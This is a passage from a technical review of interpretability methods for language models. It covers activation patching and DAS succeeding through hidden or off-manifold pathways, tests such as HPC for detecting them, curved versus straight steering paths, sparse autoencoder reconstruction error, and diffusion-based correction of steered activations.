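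Still, in the 410-million-parameter model, simpler nonlinear maps became sufficient as training progressed, and linear maps approached a perfect score only once the model had learned the task. This suggests that linear maps reflect the model's own abilities more closely, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for this intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. This could be because an objective that rewards larger effects can make a single direction outperform the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

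Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for doing so. Testing on new material helps, since the nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. But Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction worked on new names and new templates, so generalisation doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. Researchers have since studied that problem directly by planting hidden pathways and by penalising DAS for leaving the range of natural activations, as the next section describes.

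## Patches that succeed through unused pathways

In the previous section's three-unit network, a patch could succeed through a dormant unit only along a specially chosen direction. Grant and colleagues give an example that needs no search for a direction, because adding the difference between two averages is enough.

### A unit that is silent on every natural input

Their network receives an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three hidden units:

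unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and the network answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" otherwise. There are only four natural inputs, two from each class. To turn a B into an A, we add the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
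|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A", but through different units. On B1, the patch sets h₄ to −0.5, a value it never has on a natural input. Unit 3 subtracts h₄, so it becomes active and produces the whole score, although it is inactive on all four natural inputs. On B2, the whole score comes from unit 1, which has the same value as on A1.

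Grant and colleagues write that the patch flips the decision "only by activating an off-manifold circuit", but that is true only of B1. B2 is harder to judge. Unit 1 gets all of its input from h₁ on A1, but on the patched B2 it gets a third from h₄, which is 0 on both A inputs. A researcher who checked the units one at a time would find nothing unusual, even though the activation that produced their values never occurs without patching.

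They suggest checking such a patch by moving the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. In this network, both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so neither patch succeeds anymore. This confirms that both depended on an unnatural value of h₄. But (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is also the average of A1 and A2, and the network doesn't classify it as an A. The check would therefore reject any patch that ends up there, whichever pathway it used.

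### Harm depends on the claim

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it leaves the claim under test intact, and pernicious if it undermines the claim. Their main example of harmless divergence is a change that later layers ignore. If ψ is the computation from the patched layer onwards and X is a set of activations, the behavioural null-space is the set of changes v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

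Suppose a number b is always twice another number, a, and later layers use only the sign of b. Copying b = 2 into a run with a = 5 and b = 10 produces a pair that never occurs naturally. But b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

Pernicious divergence typically involves a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour when an intervention activates it. Unit 3 is one such pathway. Its activation doesn't undermine the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer "A", but it means that B1 isn't evidence that the network itself distinguishes A from B along this vector.

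A change in the null-space isn't always harmless. It may alter an intermediate layer and then cancel out before the output, which would mislead someone studying that layer. A researcher may also patch a null direction to test whether it is null. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can list all the harmless divergences without first deciding which claims matter.

A misleading patch doesn't even need a silent unit. In another of their examples, a decision depends on the sign of

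y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the answer. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The patched network gives the source's answer exactly, but h₃ and h₄, which normally decide it, haven't changed. The paper considers such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

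An intervention can also have side effects that the researcher's own prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. They extend the ReLU network with a third answer, "C", and a number c that depends on context:

score of A = unit 1 + unit 2 + ½ × unit 3

score of B = 0.25

score of C = unit 3 + c − 1

On natural inputs unit 3 is 0, so C can win only if c is above 1.25. On the patched B1, unit 3 is 0.5. A then ties with B at 0.25 (the network breaks ties in favour of A), and C wins when c is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts where c is below 0.75 would report that it changes the network's answer from B to A. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the same patch makes the network answer C, which it would not do on natural inputs with those values of c.

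### Reporting and reducing divergence

No experiment can cover every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing whether an intervention's effect depends on context. Zhu (2026) follows this advice in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a study of models made by adding together the weight changes from two fine-tuned models. The intervention removes the part of an activation that the two changes produce only in combination. At full strength it moves the activation by 1.5 to 14% of its length, at most 0.6 times the spread of the model's own activations between prompts. Zhu marks stronger doses as off-manifold and does not claim that any effect reveals the model's natural mechanism.

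Grant and colleagues also propose an automatic test. It finds the part of a patched activation that nearby natural activations of the intended class cannot account for, and adds that part to other natural activations. If no output changes by more than a chosen tolerance, the test labels the divergence harmless. In the ReLU network, the unexplained part is the change in h₄, and with a small tolerance the test flags both patches as harmful. Grant and colleagues warn that the test is only approximate, especially where dormant changes are possible.

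Nadaf (2026) implements a simpler version in *reward-lens*, a library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The library checks patched activations with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average relative to the usual variation in each direction. It labels a distant activation's divergence harmless if the effect is small and pernicious if the effect is large. But a successful patch usually has a large effect, so a patch that carries a genuine signal along with a lot of irrelevant divergence would get the same label as one that works only through a hidden pathway. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation.

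Another approach is to train interventions that stay closer to natural activations. For each patched activation ĥ, Grant and colleagues compute a counterfactual latent vector, h_CL. This is the average of natural activations that have the variable values ĥ should have if the patch worked as intended. The counterfactual latent loss is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where cos is the cosine similarity. It is smallest when ĥ matches h_CL in both length and direction.

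They first added this loss to Boundless DAS, in the experiment where a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model judges prices. With a small weight on the loss, the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations fell while interchange intervention accuracy held up. The published dataset contained few natural activations with the required values, so they constructed suitable text for each patch.

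They then trained with a modified loss alone, applied only to the directions that should carry the variables. The task was synthetic, with ten classes on a two-by-five grid and 16 additional dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance along the two meaningful dimensions was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the modified loss. Reducing the divergence did not lower accuracy on held-out classes here, which was 0.997 with ordinary DAS and 0.9988 with the modified loss.

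The new loss also did better when directions trained on one cluster of classes were tested on another. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy on the unfamiliar classes (R² = 0.73). The runs used three different objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this correlation.

The loss penalises all divergence in the directions it covers, so it also removes harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. The target, a counterfactual latent vector, can also be unnatural. If a hypothesis treats A1 and A2 in the ReLU network as the same, the target is their average, which the network classifies as B.

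### Planting pathways in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so there is no way to check whether a proposed test identifies them correctly. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

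One task is to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other is to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The researchers patched the residual stream at the subject or at the final token, and planted the pathways two or four layers later. A planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b),

where x is the normalised input to the MLP layer at the final token, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 4, b might be 4.5. The unit is then silent on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers don't change. But if a patch pushes u · x to 5.5, the unit switches on.

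Each modified model had 24 such units. Half of them used directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, which a patch can trigger simply by going too far. The rest used directions in which natural inputs barely vary. There were four kinds of pathway:

| Pathway | What the planted units do |
|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly to the residual stream, changing the score of an answer or of a random token |
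| Hijack | Drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer |
| Distributed | Spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | Spread the drive over 128 existing neurons and keep each within its natural range |

A patch that uses a silent, hijack or distributed pathway can push individual neurons outside their natural range. When it uses an in-range pathway, only the combination of neuron values is unnatural, as with the patched B2 in the ReLU network.

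Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions. They copied whole activations, added mean differences at various strengths, and patched along directions found by DAS, sometimes mixed with random directions. They trained DAS both with and without the planted pathways present. They also tried restricted DAS, which could not use the site's main directions of variation or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded directions, restricted DAS can succeed only through another pathway.

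They compared each result with what happened when they switched the planted pathways off. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the two answers. A patch is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer but the answer flips when the pathways are off. Suppose a patch puts the new answer 2 logits ahead of the old one. If the new answer still leads by 0.5 logits with the pathways off, the patch is pathway-dominated, but its success is genuine. If the old answer leads by 0.5 logits instead, the patch is a wrong-mechanism success.

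### Distance from natural activations

Liu and Chen compared possible tests by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, this is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 0.9 and 0.4, while three genuine ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A test that scores below 0.5 ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly.

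An obvious check is how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. This can be measured as the distance to the nearest natural activation, or as local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through neighbouring natural activations. Neither measure scored above 0.62 for any model, task or kind of pathway. On the gender task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so patches that worked by the wrong route tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine patches were.

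Liu and Chen offer a plausible reason. When a pathway pushes towards the expected answer, a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to produce that answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. Both distances were somewhat useful for finding pathway-dominated interventions when failures were included (0.53 to 0.84), but researchers mostly base their claims on patches that succeeded.

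Distance-based tests also give false alarms. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set the threshold of each test to catch 90% of pernicious cases. The three distances they tried, including Mahalanobis distance, then flagged 93 to 100% of the changes that later layers ignored completely. The automatic test from Grant and colleagues flagged 4% of these changes, but it was inconsistent on the language models.

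### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at what happens after the patch. They call it Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It needs natural prompts and access to the model, but no labels saying which patches went wrong:

1. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, record its range at the final token on natural prompts that produce the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, forcing any neuron that leaves this range back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers compute from the corrected values.
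3. Measure how much of the margin in favour of the answer disappears, and divide it by the typical margin on natural prompts.

Suppose the typical margin is 4 logits, and a patch puts the new answer ahead by 3. If clamping the neurons leaves the old answer ahead by 1, the patch's effect has fallen by 4 logits and HPC is 1. If the divergence doesn't affect later layers, clamping doesn't change the margin and HPC is 0.

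The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each test across the four models and two tasks.

| Test | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unexplained part to other activations | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
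| Distance of later MLP activations from natural ones | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after moving later activations towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC did well when single neurons left their range, but this is partly a result of how the test was designed. Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success by switching off the planted units, and for silent pathways, clamping those units to zero is almost the same operation. They describe the silent, hijack and distributed pathways as sanity checks and the in-range pathways as the informative test. On in-range pathways, HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. On GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on the agreement task but 0.54 on the gender task.

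Clamping each neuron separately cannot correct an unnatural combination of ordinary values. The last test in the table therefore compares each later layer's activation with its 30 nearest natural neighbours, removes whatever doesn't fit their local pattern, and then clamps the neurons. For in-range pathways, it scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and 0.85 on Qwen's agreement task. On the gender task, it scored close to chance in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48). No test worked reliably on Qwen's gender task, and Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

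Averages over many experiments also make the scores look more stable than they are. When Liu and Chen pooled individual interventions instead of averaging over experiments, HPC's scores for detectable pathways on GPT-2's gender task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. When they repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. HPC still did much better than local-PCA distance in both runs.

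### DAS and the planted pathways

DAS readily learns to use hidden pathways present during training. The table shows the percentage of its successes that were pathway-dominated and how that percentage ranged across silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Model | DAS, gender | DAS, agreement | Restricted DAS, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 76–89 |
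| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 92–98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | about 100 |

On the gender task, 81 to 100% of ordinary DAS successes depended mainly on planted pathways. The agreement task has a strong natural signal, which DAS mostly used in GPT-2, but in the larger models it used the planted pathways more often. DAS made less use of in-range pathways, and 6 to 25% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on them.

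Restricted DAS changed 8 to 26% of answers on the gender task when detectable pathways were present, and nearly all of these successes came through the pathways. In Qwen, only six or seven of the 24 experiments with each kind of pathway produced any success. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, only 20 to 51% of restricted DAS's successes came mainly through the pathways, probably because some of the genuine signal lay outside the forbidden directions.

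Even directions trained on the unmodified model could trigger the pathways. Liu and Chen applied these directions at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength. Where the pathways were detectable, 31 to 77% of the resulting successes on the gender task worked mainly through them. Training DAS on a clean model is therefore not enough to prevent this if the researcher then increases the strength.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often DAS misleads researchers in practice, because the planted pathways were deliberately strong. A patch that exceeded a unit's threshold by one natural standard deviation would change the logit difference by about 3. The experiment does show that the illusion Makelov and colleagues described can arise in models with up to 7 billion parameters if a suitable pathway exists.

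Liu and Chen also tried to steer DAS away from the pathways during training. They added a penalty for moving later MLP activations away from the values they take on natural prompts with the intended answer. Unlike the counterfactual latent loss, this penalty applies to activations after the patched site, where the hidden pathway has its effect.

On GPT-2's gender task with detectable pathways, ordinary DAS succeeded on 94 to 98% of examples, and at least 98.5% of those successes were pathway-dominated. With the penalty, it succeeded on 87 to 89%, and under 5% of those successes were pathway-dominated. Accuracy therefore fell modestly, but most successes now used the model's own route.

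The penalty helped much less when the natural route was unavailable. It reduced the success rate of restricted DAS from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways, but only from 34.5% to 30% with distributed pathways. Between 92% and 100% of the remaining successes depended mainly on the planted units. Liu and Chen advise against trusting restricted DAS even with the penalty, which they tested only on GPT-2, at one patched location.

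### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models, where the true cause of a success is unknown. Their warning sign was an HPC above 1, which means clamping later neurons removed more than a typical natural margin. They tested whole-activation patches, mean differences, ordinary DAS, and DAS directions mixed with random ones. They also added the IOI task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For each model and task, at most 0.8% of each method's successes had an HPC above 1.

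In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS could still change 24 to 33% of answers, depending on the task, when only the largest direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction were forbidden. None of those 2,232 successes showed the warning sign. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the forbidden directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued in the dispute over subspace patching.

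In Qwen2.5-7B, restricted DAS changed only 6% of answers on the agreement task, but 49 of its 154 successes showed the warning sign. When Liu and Chen forbade the four largest directions instead of one, the count was 47 of 155, so the rate was about 30% both times. On the gender task the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and on IOI there were none. All the cases came from patches at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range, rather than silent ones.

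Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot confirm the cause without planted pathways. The warning sign is also weaker evidence than a wrong-mechanism success. If a patch favours the new answer by six typical margins and clamping removes two, HPC is 2 but the patch still produces the new answer. The candidates had larger margins than ordinary patches at the same location, so some of them may not have needed the unusual activity. The "natural" ranges came from the same templated prompts as the patches, so some of the neurons may reach the values counted as unusual on more varied text.

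The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways the warning sign can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were silent, hijack or distributed, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. A model could therefore rely heavily on unnatural combinations of ordinary neuron values and still pass the check. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models Liu and Chen clamped only every second later layer. Clamping can also mislead in the other direction, because later layers may respond to it with self-repair.

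HPC can miss a patch that changes where later heads attend, because such a patch may leave every MLP neuron within its usual range. This gap is particularly important. At the 4,300 places where Tanyel and Ayvaz found a clear effect for DAS but not for whole-state patching, holding later attention patterns at their original values removed 75% of the summed DAS effect.

Changing the training objective did little to prevent these effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, it still moved the output at 4,354 of the 4,630 places where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect. Training it instead to match the model's full next-token distribution reduced the number only to 3,720. Most of these effects were smaller than the target, so capping them at the target would not have prevented them.

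## Steering along straight and curved paths

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. If natural activations lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them can leave that surface, as a straight tunnel between two cities passes below the Earth's surface. Some researchers therefore steer along curves fitted to natural activations, while others steer in a straight line and correct the result afterwards.

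### The weekday loop

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most, and averaged the activations that shared an answer. The seven averages form a loop in weekday order, and the researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through them.

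They fitted a second curve to the outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to each of the seven days and to everything else combined. Taking the square root of each probability turns ordinary distance into the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. These points also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours.

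An idealised example, with the seven days evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, shows why the path matters. Along the circle, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69 from Monday. In a straight line they are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 away, so straight-line distances understate how far apart distant days are around the circle. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is also close to the centre, 0.8 to 1.2 from every day, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them.

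Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether distances between activations match distances along the output curve. They then steered between pairs of days, months, letters or ages by replacing the activation with each of 50 points along a path. For a straight path from h₀ to h₁, these points are

(1 − t)h₀ + th₁, with t going from 0 to 1.

At each point they compared the output probabilities p with the nearest distribution q on the output curve, using

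−log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

This is 0 when p and q are identical. If p is split equally between Monday and Thursday and q is entirely Monday, it is −log √0.5, or about 0.35. The naturalness score is the sum over the 50 points, and a lower score means more natural.

| Concept | Correlation with output distance: curve / straight | Naturalness score: curve / straight |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
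| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. On some tasks, near the middle of the straight line, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer. The straight path's naturalness score was on average 2.8 times the curved path's. The absolute difference is small for weekdays, since a total of 0.93 over 50 points is about 0.02 per point.

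### A closer comparison

When steering along the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 fitted dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Along the straight line, they replaced all 4,096 dimensions with a blend of two averages, which erased whatever was specific to the prompt. This difference, rather than the path's shape, may account for some of the straight path's disadvantage.

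Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, confined both paths to the same 64 dimensions, and the advantage of the curve almost disappeared. On weekdays the scores were 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the straight line. The curve did slightly better on letters (0.0232 against 0.0261) and slightly worse on months and ages. (These scores seem to be on a different scale from those in the table.)

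Weekdays are a weak test, though, because the model's top prediction was a weekday at fewer than 5% of the points on either path, and the last point produced the target day for only 29% of pairs. The original experiment also changed only 64 dimensions along the curve, but it moved the model smoothly from day to day, and it is unclear why the rerun did not. Letters give a fairer comparison because about 80% of the points on both paths produced a letter. The curve's score for letters was only 11% lower.

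Oozeer and colleagues also point out that weak steering can get a good naturalness score because it barely changes the model's behavior. Their method learns a geometry from differences between outputs, without labelled answers, and replaces the whole activation. On ages, it gave the target a final probability of 0.79, compared with 0.14 for the other two paths. But its naturalness score was much worse than the straight line's (0.53 against 0.19, where lower is better), and it passed through only 14% of the ages in between. On weekdays, it steered more strongly and also had a far better naturalness score, 0.0085.

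Neither study compared a straight line with the fitted curve when both replaced the whole activation, so the size of the curve's advantage remains uncertain. The ordered transitions are better supported, but they are partly expected because the curve was constructed to pass through the average activation for each day in turn. The sensible outputs from points between those averages are more informative.

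### What a reconstruction leaves out

Researchers often take steering directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its reconstruction of an activation x is

SAE(x) = Σfᵢdᵢ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. (Most SAEs also add a constant, omitted here.) The reconstruction error is x − SAE(x).

Training usually minimises the squared length of this error, which weights every direction equally, even though later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose x is (10, 1) and the next layer uses only the second number. The reconstructions (9.5, 1) and (10, 0.5) have errors of the same length, about 5% of the length of x, but only the second changes the number that the next layer uses, halving it. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) therefore reports both the length of the error relative to the activation and the relative increase in the model's prediction loss when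 the reconstruction replaces the activation.

Gurnee had found that SAE reconstructions changed a model's predictions much more than random changes of the same length did, so in 2024 this gap between size and effect looked like a peculiar defect of SAEs. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed the result. But a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions mostly misses the directions in which real activations vary, so the paper also tested random changes that matched this variation. With these, the gap generally shrank, and in layer 6 it almost vanished. The paper left open why the results still differed between layers.

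GPT-2's activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions within which moving the activation has little effect on the output. Further out, the output changes sharply. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that SAE reconstructions have plateaus too, and that moving towards a reconstruction affects the model almost exactly as moving towards the real activation does. Synthetic activations built by combining SAE features behaved less like real ones. Most of that difference came from how the features were chosen and little from reconstruction error, so an unusual combination of features can be a bigger problem than the error.

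Reconstruction errors persist in larger SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and found that larger SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly as smaller ones. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still described these errors as poorly understood. It cites an estimate that the errors can reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute, and notes that few measures exist of their effect on generated text.

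One response is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output probabilities rather than the activation itself. A baseline in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) does this by inserting the reconstruction into the model during training. This prioritizes what later layers use, but the reconstruction can still differ from the original activation in any way that preserves those probabilities.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck into the model. Before each MLP layer, their transformer reduces the activation to a few features from a fixed set, and the MLP computes only from those. Because the model was trained to work with the reduced activation, it doesn't need a separate reconstruction of the original. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for an ordinary model of similar ability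 with 1.3 billion parameters. A researcher can also still set a feature to a value it never has on real inputs.

### Turning up a feature

To steer with an SAE, a researcher may multiply one feature by a factor c. If the researcher also adds the reconstruction error back, the new activation is

SAE(x) + (c − 1)fᵢdᵢ + (x − SAE(x)) = x + (c − 1)fᵢdᵢ.

Adding the reconstruction error back cancels the reconstruction and leaves ordinary steering in a straight line along dᵢ, so it doesn't prevent excessive strength. If dᵢ has length 1 and the feature's strength is 2, multiplying the strength by 10 moves the activation 18 units along dᵢ, even if the feature never goes above 5 on real text. Other features that would normally rise with it don't change.

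Such large changes are common. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, observe that a steering vector often needs to be as long as the activation or longer. Layer normalisation then becomes a likely source of trouble, because it rescales the whole activation to a standard length before the next component reads it. If the vector is at right angles to the activation and r times as long, everything already in the activation shrinks to

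1/√(1 + r²)

of its former size. This is 71% when r is 1, 45% when r is 2 and 32% when r is 3. Even if the steering direction has exactly the intended effect, later layers receive a much fainter signal from the prompt.

The most visible symptom is a loss of fluency. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) combined several SAE features into one direction and added it at a random share of token positions. In Gemma 2 2B, steering more tokens increased both repetition and perplexity (how improbable the text is according to another model). In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that came from steering all of them. When the goal was to make text more fearful or sad, steering 70% of tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect.

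Steering fewer tokens leaves the model more unaltered positions to draw on, but it doesn't make the steered activations any more natural. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered fewer tokens, the best strength per token tended to rise, so some activations moved further from their natural values while the text as a whole stayed more fluent.

### Moving steered states back

Luo and colleagues correct the activation itself. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion residual stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. During training, they mixed each activation z with random noise ε,

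(1 − t)z + tε,

and the network learned to undo the mixing. At t = 0 the activation is intact, and at t = 1 only noise is left. Starting from pure noise, the trained network produces new vectors that are hard to tell apart from real activations.

The correction mixes a steered activation with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), and a denoising network then removes the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides small details, which the network replaces with details typical of natural activations, while larger features such as the steered concept should survive. More noise corrects more of the unnatural detail but preserves less of the original signal.

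A test of the correction used 500 random SAE directions in Llama 8B, with a language model scoring each output for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept. Stronger steering without the correction made the concept clearer but the text worse. Corrected outputs expressed the concept more strongly than uncorrected ones at the same level of fluency. In one example about scientific testing methods, SAE steering repeated a single phrase, while the corrected version produced a readable sentence that mentioned official testing methods.

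The correction also improved the trade-off for three personality traits. For an "evil" persona, corrected steering with a coefficient of 3 was as fluent as ordinary steering with a coefficient of 2, though both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. In tests on a smaller model, diffusion models trained with more compute gave better results, and the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

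The correction raised the language model's loss by 0.051 when applied to unsteered activations, compared with 0.198 when SAE reconstructions replaced those activations. Luo and colleagues suggest that the reconstructions lie further from natural activations, but the difference may also reflect a smaller overall error from the correction.

### Declining validity

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a general account of why strong steering damages output. They start from a pair of answers to the same question, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, with probabilities P₊ and P₋. Preference and utility are then

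preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)].

Suppose steering changes the two probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.18 and 0.02. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20, although the wanted answer has become less likely. Utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39, because the total probability of other text has risen from 0.6 to 0.8.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in a Gemma and a Qwen model while varying the strength m. Preference changed roughly in proportion to m at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on either side. Changes to the model's weights gave similar curves, so the pattern isn't specific to steering vectors.

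Their explanation relies on several assumptions:

- For inputs the model handles well, activations lie on or near a low-dimensional set, the activation manifold.
- Later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from this set. Xu and colleagues call this reliability validity, and assume that its decline causes most of the damage.
- Preference and utility are independent, and the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility.

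They describe the decline with a formula chosen for convenience,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p),

where m₀ is the strength at which the path is closest to the manifold, and L and p control how quickly validity declines. Preference is then (αm + β)D(m) + b, and utility is βD(m) + b, with β and b fitted separately for each. Take α = 1, β = b = m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1. As m goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, preference goes from 0.8 to 1, 0.8 and 0.47, so beyond a certain point stronger steering weakens even the intended effect.

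The formulas fit the measured curves with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative steering, which makes eight adjustable numbers for utility and nine for preference. A smooth curve with so many adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines, whatever causes them. The fit doesn't measure how far any activation is from a manifold, so it is much stronger evidence for the shape of the decline than for the manifold explanation. Layer normalisation could also produce a gradual decline by shrinking the prompt's signal.

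Xu and colleagues used the analysis to design a training objective that rewards preference while keeping both answers probable. In most of their tests, steering trained with this objective expressed the target concept more strongly than the alternatives did. This is useful for steering, but the objective penalises the loss of utility directly, so it would make sense even if the manifold account were wrong.

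### From fluent output to natural mechanism

Wurgaft and colleagues found some support for the idea that when a steered model writes fluently, it does so in its usual way. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting the search from a straight line. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the values were only 0.47 and 0.24.

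But on every task except weekdays, the search needed a penalty on activations of unusual length, to keep it from finding what the researchers call a "high-norm shortcut". Different activations can evidently produce much the same natural-looking output, so one cannot tell from the output alone which activations produced it.

Researchers can also improve fluency without making the activations more natural. In all their steering experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of words the model has already used. The penalty acts on the choice of the next word, after the steered activations have had their effect, so less repetitive text is not evidence that those activations were closer to natural ones.

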